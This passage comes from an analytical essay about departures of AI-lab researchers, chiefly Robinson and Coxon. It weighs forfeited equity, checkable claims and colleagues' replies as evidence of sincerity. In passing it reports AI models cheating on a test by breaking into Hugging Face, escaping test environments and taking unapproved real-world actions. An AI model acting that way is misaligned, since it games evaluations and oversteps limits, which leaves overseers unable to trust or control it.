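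On October 2, the day before Robinson's essay appeared, the Wall Street Journal reported that three safety researchers had lost their jobs at OpenAI. The company said an investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information. Achiam, by then a former employee, said safety researchers shouldn't have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but that the type of information mattered greatly and OpenAI had not disclosed enough about it. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported no connection with Robinson's resignation. Even so, the news would have reminded colleagues considering a public complaint that they could lose their jobs for mishandling information.

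Someone who has already left a lab can still be sued for breaching confidentiality. Coverage of Sharma, Hitzig and Robinson mentions no such lawsuit. They may have avoided one partly by revealing little confidential information. Sharma's letter was too general to reveal much, Hitzig discussed an announced product, and Robinson relied heavily on failures that OpenAI had already disclosed. California's whistleblower law protects some reports to the authorities but not magazine essays, so a former employee who published an internal test result would take a much greater legal risk than these three appear to have taken.

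Legal risk makes vague warnings hard to interpret. The writer may have nothing specific to report, or the specifics may be confidential. Sharma's letter is consistent with either explanation.

### Claims that could turn out false

A vague warning is also safe for the writer's reputation, because no later discovery can show that it was wrong. A specific, checkable claim is riskier, because former colleagues may contradict it, documents may surface, or a court may examine it. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that Balaji accused OpenAI of breaking copyright law when it trained its models, an allegation that judges can test.

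Suppose a leaver who is publicly discredited suffers a loss of 50 in trust and future work. Suppose also that a false checkable claim has a 60% chance of being exposed, and a true one has a 5% chance of being wrongly discredited. The expected loss is then 30 for a false claim and 2.5 for a true one. This difference of 27.5 depends on whether the claim is true, whereas a forfeited share grant costs a mistaken person as much as a correct one. The risk also gives sincere people a reason to check their facts before publishing, so a checkable claim is some evidence that the speaker is right as well as honest.

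The three leavers differ considerably here:

| Claim | Who could check it? | What would count against it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma: it is hard to let values govern actions | Nobody | Nothing in particular |
| Hitzig: later ads may break OpenAI's rules | Anyone, over several years | Ads that keep to the rules, though only weakly |
| Hitzig: OpenAI already maximises daily users | OpenAI staff | Internal targets that show otherwise |
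| Robinson: he met no colleague with experience in aviation, nuclear or financial safety | Current and former staff | Someone with that background who worked with him |

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous* contrasts Hitzig's warning about something real and imminent with Sharma's unnamed crisis. Her warning is more concrete because she names a product and explains how it could cause harm. But she wrote that she was *worried* about later ads, so even ten years of harmless ads wouldn't prove her wrong, and she risked less on the prediction than its detail suggests.

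Robinson's remark about his colleagues is probably the best checkable claim in the three departures. It reveals no trade secret, and a single former airline safety engineer at OpenAI could embarrass him by coming forward. He limited that risk by describing only the people he had encountered, and OpenAI has thousands of employees. But if the company had hired such experts to work on safety, Robinson would very likely have met one, because he was in charge of its safety reports. Pusateri's published reply didn't name any. If the claim is accurate, it shows a gap in OpenAI's expertise, but not that the company broke a promise or hid a danger.

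### What Robinson was in a position to know

Someone who oversees a safety report has to learn what the tests found and what the company plans to publish, so Robinson's old job put him in an unusually good position to notice any gap between the two. His job would matter for this reason even if he had given up nothing by leaving.

Suppose a lab has suppressed a serious test result. The person running its safety reports might have a 60% chance of discovering this, and a salesperson 5%. If each would have a 2% chance of wrongly believing it at a lab that had suppressed nothing, the report writer's belief has a likelihood ratio of 30 and the salesperson's has 2.5. The salesperson's belief would still be much weaker evidence even if they gave up ten times as much money by resigning.

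Published accounts of Robinson's essay don't mention any suppressed result or falsified report. Given his access, this is mildly reassuring about the 12 reports he oversaw. If he would certainly have mentioned any result he believed had been suppressed, the omission has a likelihood ratio of 0.40/0.98, or about 0.41. If confidentiality would have stopped him four times out of five, the ratio is about 0.88, which should hardly change anyone's mind. He also shared responsibility for the reports, which could have made him reluctant to criticise them.

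Robinson's access gives less support to his claims about nuclear power stations and the culture of Silicon Valley. Many outsiders know more about reactor safety than he does. His essay also quotes a public warning by Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, that AI could soon cause an irreversible loss of control. Readers can assess that warning without relying on Robinson.

### Attention and new posts

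One objection to counting career losses is that people who leave publicly also gain from it. Sharma's post received over a million views, according to The American Bazaar. Hitzig wrote for the New York Times, and Robinson wrote for The Atlantic and gave an NPR interview a week later (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). Such publicity can lead to book contracts, speaking fees and posts at policy organisations. Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, though he wrote that "the decision to speak out is mine alone".

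The objection has some force, especially for someone who already wanted a career in policy or the media. It fits Sharma poorly, since Tech Brew reports that he planned to become "invisible". Robinson's hiring of a publicist suggests that he wanted a large audience, but a person who sincerely thinks the public is in danger would want one too, and might need help dealing with reporters.

The rewards of resigning may also be shrinking. 爱范儿 describes commenters on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who were tired of resignation essays and joked that a new one appeared every two weeks. Some suspected that Robinson's essay was covert marketing for OpenAI's stock market listing. Someone who resigns now can expect more mockery than Kokotajlo received in 2024.

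Attention weakens the signal more when the person leaving gives a vague warning than when they make a claim others can check. If attention is worth 10 in the earlier example, someone making a false checkable claim still expects to lose 20, while someone making a true one expects to gain 7.5. A vague warning can't be refuted, so sincere and insincere writers both gain 10. A large audience can also make a false checkable claim riskier, because it is more likely to include a former colleague who knows the claim is false.

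## Jacob Coxon, 2026: leaving Anthropic before his shares vested

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after four months at the company and two months before he would have owned any of its shares. His announcement on X drew over 150 million views in about two days (Forlini, 2026), compared with roughly one million for Sharma's letter in the same time (Fortune, 2026). Some commentators took the lost shares as proof that Coxon meant what he wrote. But he told a reporter that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, so the shares he gave up need to be considered separately from what he alleged.

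### From building models to warning about them

Coxon is a 27-year-old from Britain who studied mathematics at Cambridge. He joined OpenAI in 2023, where he worked on GPT-4o among other projects, and moved to Anthropic in the spring of 2026. At both companies he did research on pretraining, the stage when a language model learns from an enormous body of text. He had spent three years making models more capable, whereas many of the best-known researchers who left AI labs with public warnings had worked on safety, according to The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, a reprint of a TIME interview.

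Coxon worked on pretraining rather than safety, which makes his fear a little more informative about what lab staff believe. People who already worry about AI tend to choose safety jobs, so a frightened safety researcher may have been frightened before joining. A pretraining researcher has a reason to think the work is worthwhile, because otherwise they would regret doing it. When TIME asked Coxon whether he regretted it, he answered "Definitely", though he added that the world looked very different three years ago. But labs employ many people to improve their models, and one researcher's fear doesn't show that the rest are frightened too.

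In his posts, Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this was not a marketing stunt. "Neither company is acting responsibly", he wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He thought OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they didn't trust any rival to be as careful.

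Coxon told TIME that no single breakthrough had made him leave. He had concluded that AI progress was speeding up and that nobody had it under control. He cited AI's recent results in mathematics as evidence of the speedup, and the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI's models carried out to cheat on a test, as evidence of the lack of control. Both were public knowledge. He had joined Anthropic only that spring, so he presumably thought then that working there was acceptable. He seems to have changed his mind mostly because of public events, and because it took him time to "fully internalize emotionally" that things might go badly wrong.

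### What the six-month cliff cost him

The day after he resigned, Coxon told Axios that Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before any of their stock vests. Axios relied on his word, but he would have been foolish to invent this, because thousands of people at Anthropic know their own vesting terms and any of them could have contradicted him.

Press coverage gives no figure for the size of his grant. It is still possible to work out which part of the loss came from leaving when he did. Take the invented grant used earlier for OpenAI, worth $4.8 million and vesting at $100,000 a month over four years, and apply a six-month cliff:

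| Leaves after | Keeps | Forfeits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months, like Coxon | $0 | $4.8m |
| 6 months | $0.6m | $4.2m |
| 12 months | $1.2m | $3.6m |

Leaving in September, after four months, instead of in November cost this employee $600,000 in shares and two months' salary. Of the $600,000, $400,000 was for months already worked, and the employee would have kept it at a lab with no cliff, such as OpenAI since the previous December. A headline writer would put the loss at $4.8 million, but the other $4.2 million was payment for work after the sixth month. The employee never did that work and can spend the time doing something else.

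The $600,000 is the most revealing part of what Coxon gave up, because it would have been so easy to keep. Someone who was bored, exhausted or at odds with a manager could have stayed eight more weeks and left with the shares. So could someone who believed AI was dangerous but felt no great urgency about saying so. Quitting at four months mostly makes sense for someone who would find those eight weeks very unpleasant, has an offer that covers the loss, or has some other reason to leave immediately. No reporter has described Coxon receiving a rival offer.

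He had another possible reason to hurry. AI models from several companies had recently escaped their closed test environments, and reporters were paying attention. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reports that when Wired asked Coxon why his warning had drawn attention when so many similar ones had not, he said it was "basically a question of timing". He had also given the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted. A person who wanted the largest possible audience might well have preferred September to November, even at a cost of $600,000. As with Robinson's publicist, that doesn't make him insincere, but it means the money he gave up isn't a pure measure of how unbearable he found the work.

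The shares were also likely to be easier to sell than most forfeited equity. Nolan reported on September 9 that Anthropic might list as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so Coxon could expect his first shares to vest around the time public trading began. Trading began on November 19, within a couple of weeks of his six-month date. Kokotajlo had to discount his OpenAI units heavily because he didn't know whether he would ever be allowed to sell them. Coxon had much less reason to discount his shares, although a person who expects catastrophe within a few years will put less value on money that arrives later.

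### What he kept

Coxon told Axios that he still owns equity in OpenAI, but he hasn't said how much. If he spent about 32 months there and received a single four-year grant with steady vesting, he kept two-thirds of it and forfeited one-third when he moved to Anthropic. Lateral moves usually come with a new grant that makes up for the forfeited shares, so by leaving Anthropic before the vesting cliff, he may have lost both those shares and their replacement.

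Andrew Ho's shares give a very rough idea of scale. Roytburg reported that Ho left OpenAI after eight months with about $700,000 of vested equity. At the same monthly rate, 32 months would bring $2.8 million. The true figure could be much higher or lower. Coxon joined earlier than Ho, and shares granted early in a company's rise tend to gain the most, but he may have received a smaller grant or sold some of his shares in a tender offer.

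Whatever the amount, Coxon almost certainly wasn't risking his family's security the way Kokotajlo thought he was risking his own. Losing $600,000 is less painful for someone with $2.8 million elsewhere than for someone with nothing else, and "he gave up all his Anthropic equity" describes the proportion he lost, not the dollar amount. Axios contrasted Coxon with researchers who had resigned over safety after years of work. They presumably kept their vested stock, while he kept none, but a senior researcher with several overlapping grants may have forfeited many more dollars by leaving than a new hire's whole award was worth.

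Coxon may lose more in salary by leaving the industry than he lost in unvested shares, although the vesting date got the attention. A researcher with pretraining experience at two leading labs could presumably find a very well-paid job at a third. Coxon told interviewers that he hoped to write about what the world will look like as AI advances, as Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project does, or perhaps to work for an auditing or transparency body. If he could earn $2 million a year at a lab and earns $200,000 as a commentator, each year outside costs him $1.8 million, three times what he would have kept by waiting until November. Unlike the loss of his shares, he can stop this loss at any time by returning to a lab, if one will hire him.

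Gizmodo pointed out that Coxon also gained from leaving, since he had a Wikipedia article within a day and would have more choices of work than the week before. But he could hardly have counted on this. The closest precedent was Sharma's letter, which had about 5,000 reposts after two days and led to no comparable fame. In early September, Coxon could reasonably have expected a few days of press coverage, and, as with Kokotajlo's equity, the gains should be judged by what he could have expected at the time.

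### How others used the forfeiture

Axios called Coxon a whistleblower in its headline and wrote that the news about his equity "raises the stakes" on his resignation. The lost shares are strong evidence that Coxon believed his own warning, but they don't make it more likely that AI will kill everyone by 2030, since a mistaken person would have lost them too. "Whistleblower" is also a strange word for someone who disclosed nothing secret. Gizmodo expressed astonishment at the size of the reaction to what it called "not-at-all breaking news", and noted that Coxon accepted that he wasn't revealing any hidden beliefs of the industry's leaders.

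NDTV, the Indian broadcaster, made the argument from sacrifice most directly. It reported that people who raise alarms about an employer usually wait until their money is safe and that Coxon didn't, which is a fair summary of why the date matters. NDTV also reported that he didn't want to make Anthropic more valuable if he no longer believed in what it was building. His words to Axios were less noble and more useful: "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He was answering a suspicion about his motives, and NDTV turned the answer into a statement of conscience. Retellings can easily add motives to a forfeiture in this way, until readers who haven't seen the original interview think they know why someone gave up the money.

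Taylor Lorenz, a technology journalist, called the posts "sanctimonious doomer posting". Coxon replied that the word "doomer" was "kind of insane", because the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed a statement in 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. His reply is a good answer to the charge that his view is eccentric, but it doesn't address the charge of sanctimony, which is about tone and has no bearing on whether he is right.

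Forlini had a different complaint, that Coxon "fails to answer the most essential question" of what people are supposed to do. Coxon did make one request in his posts, urging lab researchers to consider calling "for different conditions" instead of putting their heads down. He also told TIME that at minimum he wanted the leading companies to agree not to speed up recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. Forlini's complaint was still reasonable on September 10, because neither request gave ordinary readers anything to do.

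By November he had a much fuller answer. *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026) describes a public conversation at Stanford with the political scientist Rob Reich, in which Coxon proposed that no more than 5% of AI computing power go to training new models. Monitors on the chips would track what they were computing, and an international agency, perhaps modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, would check the results. He thought the public's role was to put pressure on governments. The shares he lost are not evidence of whether this policy would work.

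### The marketing charge

Sceptics have long suspected that AI companies warn of doom as a form of advertising, because investors might pay more for a stake in a product powerful enough to end civilisation. There was some reason for this suspicion in September 2026, when Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public and OpenAI was preparing to do the same. Coxon anticipated the suspicion in his first post.

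Coxon owned no Anthropic shares, so the simplest version of the charge, that he was promoting shares he owned, is wrong about Anthropic. But he did own shares in OpenAI, and excitement about the power of AI in general could raise the value of both companies. His remark to Axios was therefore true about Anthropic but didn't fully answer the suspicion.

But the retained shares can't plausibly explain what he did. Suppose again that waiting until November would have brought him $600,000, and that his OpenAI holding is worth $2.8 million. To make up the loss, his posts would have had to raise OpenAI's share price by 21%. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in August, so one resignation at a different company would have had to add about $180 billion to its value. If his holding were $10 million, the posts would still have had to add about $51 billion. He also could have tried this without giving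 anything up, by making the same frightening statements in November, when he would have had shares in both companies.

He is also campaigning against his own investment. He accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly and called for limits on training that would badly hurt its business. If such limits cut OpenAI's value by a fifth, he would lose $560,000 on the invented holding. The shares he kept are therefore weak evidence that he is sincere. The evidence is weak because no single campaigner is likely to bring about such a law, and he may think so too.

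A subtler version of the charge doesn't require Coxon to profit. He could have been sincere and still have helped Anthropic by telling the world that its staff are thoughtful people with a terrifyingly powerful technology. It is hard to know whether his posts had this effect. Anthropic went public ten weeks later in what KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* calls a record listing, so the posts evidently did Anthropic no lasting harm with investors, but there were many other reasons to want the shares. Even if the posts did help Anthropic, that gives no reason to think that the warning is false or that Coxon didn't believe it.

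### Would giving away the OpenAI shares help?

Coxon could remove the remaining doubt about his motives by giving away his OpenAI equity. This would be a new costly act, and if the equity is worth anything like $2.8 million, it would cost him more than leaving before the cliff did. He could also then say that he has no financial interest in any AI company.

Donating the shares probably wouldn't give many people good reason to change their minds, because the case for Coxon's sincerity is already strong. Suppose an outsider is 95% sure that he believes what he says, and that a sincere person in his position is five times as likely as an insincere one to give the shares away. The donation should raise the outsider's confidence to about 99%. It should barely change the outsider's estimate of the danger from AI, because the outsider was already treating him as sincere.

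By comparison, all seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, KQED reports. The pledge is some evidence that they aren't building AI mainly to get rich, but it gives someone who thinks their strategy is reckless no reason to think it less reckless.

Keeping the shares may even make Coxon a better critic in one way. A commentator who depends on speaking fees and subscriptions has a reason to keep the audience alarmed, while one with savings can risk being dull or admitting a mistake. OpenAI also controls when holders can sell, so he may not be able to donate the equity whenever he likes. He could promise to donate the proceeds, but a promise is easier to make than a donation. It would be more useful to publish how many shares he has, so that readers could judge his financial motives from actual figures.

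### What he said about Anthropic

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. This is the most important statement in the interview, but it has had much less attention than the one about equity. He worried about what would come later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He thought that oversight of the models could suffer too.

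This forecast about incentives would apply to any company in the same race. It is also favourable testimony from a critic of Anthropic. Coxon had just said publicly that the company was gambling with everyone's lives. He could easily have hinted at something worse, and doing so would probably have been popular, so there is good reason to believe him when he told Axios that he hadn't seen anything worse.

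That should reassure an outsider slightly, which few people would expect from the most famous resignation in Anthropic's history. Coxon was a pretraining researcher who had been there for four months. Unlike Robinson at OpenAI, he wasn't in charge of safety reports, and he could easily have missed a skipped review in another department. If we assume he had a 20% chance of noticing if Anthropic had compromised safety in this way, and a 1% chance of wrongly thinking it had if it hadn't, then his seeing nothing has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81. An outsider who began with a 20% credence in such a compromise should lower it to about 17%.

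His testimony also covers only compromises made to stay ahead of rivals, and a lab can have other faults, such as carelessness. Models in internal testing at Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unapproved actions in the outside world. These failures support Coxon's view that the technology isn't under control, and some are problems inside a particular lab, but the public didn't need him to learn of them. On the day he appeared on PBS News' evening programme, OpenAI announced six more cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models, according to *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (PBS News, 2026).

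Coxon described a few things about each company that outsiders couldn't have known. He told Axios that at Anthropic there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. By his account in The Bhutanese, discussion of risk was more guarded at OpenAI, partly because frequent leaks made candour difficult, and many more of the staff were there just for the money or hadn't thought about the stakes. He hedged the first remark heavily, and the second is a general impression from someone who had chosen to leave. Still, very few people have worked at both labs and spoken publicly about them, and his comparison favours Anthropic, the one he quit in protest. Anyone who treats his resignation as a sign that Anthropic is worse than OpenAI has to explain why he thinks nearly the opposite.

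His language was harsher by November, when he said at Stanford that the leading labs "only give lip service to slowing down in order to appease their employees", who might otherwise leave in large numbers. He also accused Anthropic of leaping straight for recursive self-improvement. If a company publicly says it wants to slow down but its leaders don't intend to, that is close to an internal problem, because outsiders can't see what the leaders intend.

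The shares Coxon lost in September lend very little support to this newer accusation, because he had already given them up and would have lost the same amount whatever he said two months later. Grayson's account of the event includes no document or conversation that would back the accusation up. It describes Coxon reasoning from the labs' financial incentives, which anyone can do. There is evidence on both sides. Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had each taken steps to pause some training while they investigated what their models had done, and a pause sets a lab back in a race. But OpenAI also told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

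### The colleagues who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon's main factual claim within a day of the resignation. Hubinger had better access than Coxon and had forfeited no shares. He replied on X that "Jacob is correct here—we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and wasn't clearly on track to get one. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) includes Hubinger's admission about the missing plan in its summary.

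Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, posted separately and in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that senior staff tend to worry more than junior ones. He blamed commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors for the companies' decision to carry on, and wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

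The replies from Hubinger and Marks are better evidence that people building AI fear it than Coxon's resignation is, because they are describing their own beliefs and he was describing those of his colleagues, including them. Hubinger is also much better placed than a pretraining researcher to know whether a plan for aligning superintelligence exists, because making one is close to his job. An outsider could learn nearly everything in Coxon's main claim from these two replies without ever hearing that he lost any equity.

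It was awkward for Hubinger to announce that his employer had no plan for the central problem of its field a few weeks before it asked the public to invest. But he probably didn't expect to be punished, because Anthropic has always presented itself as the lab that takes these dangers most seriously, and companies have to list their risks in a prospectus anyway. He presumably owns Anthropic shares, so the marketing charge fits him better than it fits Coxon. It still doesn't fit very well, because a salesman might boast that his product is dangerously powerful but would be unlikely to add that nobody knows how to make it safe.

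Although Hubinger used the word "correct," the agreement with Coxon was only partial. Coxon's main claim concerned the end of this decade, while Hubinger's figure covers the next ten years. If the risk were spread evenly over that time, a 10% chance in ten years would mean only about 4% by the end of 2030, though Hubinger gave no such breakdown and may well think the early years are the most dangerous. Coxon also called escape from human control "the default trajectory in the next couple of years" unless people act, which is a much stronger claim than a chance somewhere above one in ten. Hubinger also politely disagreed with the claim that neither company is acting responsibly, writing that Anthropic is "trying its best."

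There is also a selection effect, because employees who thought Coxon was talking nonsense had little reason to say so on X during a huge public row. But other evidence suggests concern is common in the industry. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading labs had signed a letter asking for tools to slow the automated development of AI. A 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, which Nolan cites, found that the typical respondent gave a 5% chance to AI advances causing extinction or something similarly bad.

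Coxon discussed his decision with many colleagues before he left and found broad agreement that the industry's course carried serious risks. If so many people at the labs are worried, quitting separates the worried from the unworried much less neatly than Spence's model suggests. Coxon told TIME that his colleagues stayed because of "this atmosphere of almost resignation". They thought the race would happen anyway and that the best they could do was to make their own part of it safer. Hubinger and Coxon may therefore differ less about the danger than about whether a worried person does more good inside a lab or outside it. The lost shares show how strongly Coxon felt about where he could do more good, and a well-run lab in a frightening industry could also lose people over that question.

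### Doubts about what leaving achieved

Two months after the resignation, Coxon told a full room of about 200 people at Stanford, "I very much feel like I'm still shouting into the wind." Grayson reports that he worried he hadn't been effective enough, despite the enormous audience for his posts.

He also seemed uncomfortable campaigning. He told the audience that political activism was "kind of cringe" and that it was a shame anyone had to do it. When Reich asked if he would prefer a benevolent technocrat to solve all the problems, he said that ideally he would. After the event, he said that more people needed to start "publicly freaking out". None of this is what one would expect from someone who quit for fame, although people can dislike campaigning and still enjoy the attention.

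His doubts don't weaken the inference from September, since an act can show what someone believed at the time even if it later proves futile. They do bear on how much influence he gave up by leaving. He thinks protest aimed at companies works less well than organising nationally, and that governments will eventually have to coordinate with each other. If he is right, a pretraining researcher four months into the job had little influence over the outcome to give up.

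One piece of advice Coxon gave at Stanford is in some tension with his own decision to leave. Reich asked what technically minded students should do with their careers, and Coxon said they had about a year to contribute at labs like OpenAI and Anthropic before AI took over improving itself. "You've got a year to add something", he told them, "and after that, it's all politics for all of us". He had himself left with most of that year remaining, though he may have meant only that the opportunity is closing, or that some kinds of work at a lab are still worth doing.

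## What each departure cost, and who would have paid it

"Not disclosed" in this table covers both people who kept something private and people whom no reporter seems to have asked.

| Who left | Vested equity risked | Unvested equity lost | Equity kept | Next job | Limits on speech | What they alleged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo (OpenAI, 2024) | About $1.7m | Not disclosed | All vested units | AI forecasting nonprofit | Confidentiality; refused the ban on criticism | Skipped safety review; OpenAI won't act responsibly |
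| Leike (OpenAI, 2024) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Similar post at Anthropic | Not disclosed | Safety neglected; team short of compute |
| Meta's recruits (OpenAI, 2025) | None reported | Not disclosed; Meta offered to replace it | Any vested shares | Better-paid work at Meta | Not disclosed | Mostly nothing |
| Sharma (Anthropic, 2026) | None reported | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Poetry degree | Not disclosed | Nothing specific |
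| Hitzig (OpenAI, 2026) | None reported | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Harvard fellowship | Not disclosed | Advertising will erode OpenAI's principles |
| Robinson (OpenAI, 2026) | None reported | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | A "broken" culture of trial and error |
| Coxon (Anthropic, 2026) | None, as none had vested | Whole grant, size not disclosed | OpenAI shares, amount not disclosed | None announced | Not disclosed | Both labs irresponsible, but no safety compromise seen at Anthropic |

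The only dollar figure in the table is Kokotajlo's $1.7 million, and he kept the money. Meta's recruits probably gained more than they gave up, but outsiders can't rank the other six by how much they sacrificed. Even complete equity figures wouldn't make a ranking possible, because the same grant can be a large loss to one person and a trivial one to another.

### How the next job changes the cost

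Take an invented researcher who quits and forfeits unvested shares worth $2 million on paper. The company is private, so she couldn't have sold them freely, and she would have borne the risk of a fall in the price while she waited. She takes 30% off for this, which makes the shares worth $1.4 million to her. Her net cost then depends on where she goes:

| Next job | Shares forfeited | What the new job adds or takes away | Net cost |
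|---|---|---|---|
| Rival lab | $1.4m | $1.8m signing award | −$0.4m (a gain) |
| Nonprofit | $1.4m | $0.3m less pay a year for three years | $2.3m |

Whether she joined the rival or the nonprofit, a newspaper could report that she walked away from $2 million. That figure would overstate her loss by $2.4 million if she joined the rival and understate it by $0.3 million if she joined the nonprofit.

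The discount matters a lot when the rival's offer is close to what she is giving up. At 10% instead of 30%, her old shares are worth $1.8 million to her and the award exactly replaces them. If the rival pays the award in its own private shares and she discounts both sets by 30%, the award is worth only $1.26 million and she loses $140,000 by moving. Two people who agree on every published figure could therefore disagree about whether she made a sacrifice.

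The three-year limit is arbitrary too. The move costs her $4.4 million if she stays at the nonprofit for ten years on the same terms, and $1.7 million if she goes back to a lab after one year. When people resign, neither they nor anyone else knows how long they will stay away from the labs.

The unvested shares count in full in the example because she works equally hard in either job. Someone who leaves to rest or study gets their time back, which has some value. Sharma, for example, probably gave up a lot of income to study poetry, but he presumably also wanted the degree.

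Leike and Meta's recruits belong near the rival row, and Kokotajlo belongs near the nonprofit one. Coxon seems to belong near the nonprofit row too, since AFP's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that he decided to leave the industry, not just Anthropic.

### The same loss on a larger fortune

How much a $1.4 million loss matters depends on how much money a person has. An employee with $3 million in total, including the shares, would lose 47% of it by leaving. A colleague with $30 million would lose less than 5%, and would have to give up about $14 million to lose 47%.

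Economists often assume that each halving of someone's wealth hurts about equally, however rich they were to begin with. Kokotajlo expected to fall from about $2 million to $300,000, which is 2.7 halvings. In the earlier invented figures, Coxon kept $2.8 million of OpenAI shares and gave up $600,000 by not waiting until November, which is about 0.3 of a halving. On this assumption, Kokotajlo's expected loss was nearly ten times as painful as Coxon's, though it was less than three times as large in dollars.

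This comparison leaves out future earnings, which are the main asset of most people in their twenties and thirties. If each man also expected to earn $10 million over his career, Kokotajlo's expected loss would be only about three times as painful as Coxon's. A well-known researcher is much better placed than an office manager with the same small savings, because a lab would probably hire the researcher again.

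A resignation is weaker evidence of conviction when the person is very rich. A contented employee with $30 million might leave after a bad month and hardly notice the forfeited shares.

A rich employee's decision to stay is a little more informative than a less wealthy colleague's. A junior engineer with a mortgage may dislike what the lab is doing and stay for the salary, but someone who could retire tomorrow must have another reason. They may approve of the lab, find the work interesting, or hope to change things from inside.

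### Who else would have left at that price?

Spence's model makes it important to ask, for each departure, who else would have accepted the same loss.

People who expect a catastrophe are one group that gives up less by leaving. Suppose the researcher's shares, worth $1.4 million to a typical colleague after the discount, can be sold in three years. If she thinks there is a 40% chance that AI kills everyone before then, they are worth $840,000 to her. A colleague who puts the chance at 1% values them at about $1.39 million. Leaving therefore costs her about $550,000 less than it costs him, before counting how unpleasant she finds the work.

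Kokotajlo's published forecasts allow a rough version of this calculation. He gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 70% chance of an AI catastrophe. If he treated these as independent and expected catastrophe soon after AGI, he would have seen a 35% chance that his money would be useless to him by about 2027. On those assumptions, his $1.7 million of units were worth about $1.1 million to him, before any discount for being hard to sell. He probably expected some delay between AGI and catastrophe, so the true reduction was likely smaller.

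A researcher who expects AI to kill everyone within three years has reason to discount their shares, so giving them up costs that researcher less than it costs a colleague who doesn't expect this. The difference helps a resignation show that someone believes AI is dangerous, but it doesn't help show fault at one lab, because the researcher would have the same reason to discount shares in even the most careful lab.

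Expecting rapid progress in AI can also make shares worth *more* to an employee. The same researcher might think that AI will triple the value of her employer's shares if the world survives. With a 60% chance of survival, the expected value of her holding is then $2.52 million, compared with the roughly $1.4 million her contented colleague would assign it. Leaving would then cost her more than it would cost him. If she leaves anyway, her distress at staying must outweigh that loss.

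Which effect is stronger probably depends partly on what the person wants money for. Someone who would spend it on a house might care little about the extra wealth in a world that AI had already made rich. Shares that can't be sold for three years may be of little use to someone who wants to spend the money on preventing a catastrophe, because they need it before the catastrophe happens.

Other people would leave cheaply for reasons that have nothing to do with danger:

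| The leaver's situation | Personal cost of forfeiting the $1.4m of shares |
|---|---|
| No unusual beliefs or plans | $1.4m |
| Gives catastrophe a 40% chance of coming first | $0.84m |
| Expects the shares to lose half their value | $0.7m |
| Planned to give 80% of them away | $0.28m |
| Had already decided to leave | No extra cost |

An employee who thinks the shares are overvalued has less reason to stay for them, whatever they think of the lab's safety. Andrew Ho, who advised his colleagues to sell, based his doubts on the economics of the whole AI industry. If an employee instead expected the price to fall because they had seen an internal problem that was bound to become public, their pessimism would be evidence about the lab. The forfeiture would look the same from outside in both cases, so an outsider would have to ask why the employee thought the price was too high.

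Planned donations make the cost harder to judge. A researcher who had pledged 80% of her $1.4 million in shares would have kept only $280,000 for herself, so quitting hardly changes how she lives. But the charities she had chosen lose $1.12 million, and if she cares about them as much as about her own comfort, the whole $1.4 million still counts as a cost. She may also think that warning the public will do more good than the donation would have. Many people who worry about AI give to efforts to reduce the risk, so this could apply to quite a few of them.

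Someone who had already decided to leave would lose the shares anyway, so denouncing the lab costs them no additional equity. People may decide to leave because of illness, a partner's new job, or a four-year grant that has nearly finished vesting. An outsider should then treat the accusation as cheap talk, apart from any risk to the speaker's reputation or legal position.

There is less reason to suspect that Kokotajlo and Coxon were leaving anyway, because Kokotajlo accepted a further expected loss by refusing to sign and Coxon didn't wait for his November vesting date. Nothing comparable is known about Sharma, Hitzig or Robinson. That doesn't mean they were leaving anyway, but knowing the size of any grants they forfeited wouldn't rule that out.

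Past forecasts, a public giving pledge, or sales in earlier tender offers can show outsiders what someone thought their shares were worth before they had a resignation to justify. That valuation matters less when the loss is very large, since even someone who values their shares at half price would rarely give up $10 million on a whim.

People also won't necessarily leave just because leaving would cost them little. Evan Hubinger has some reason to value his Anthropic shares less because of the same risk, but he was still at the company when he wrote the reply to Coxon that Stanciuc reports.

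### Costs already paid and costs that come later

Forfeited shares are lost whether or not the warning turns out to be true, but other costs arise only if the speaker fails to live up to what they said. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) drew this distinction for national leaders who want to convince a rival state that they will fight. A leader can *sink costs* by doing something expensive in advance, such as mobilising troops, or *tie hands* by making a public threat, so that voters will punish them if they back down.

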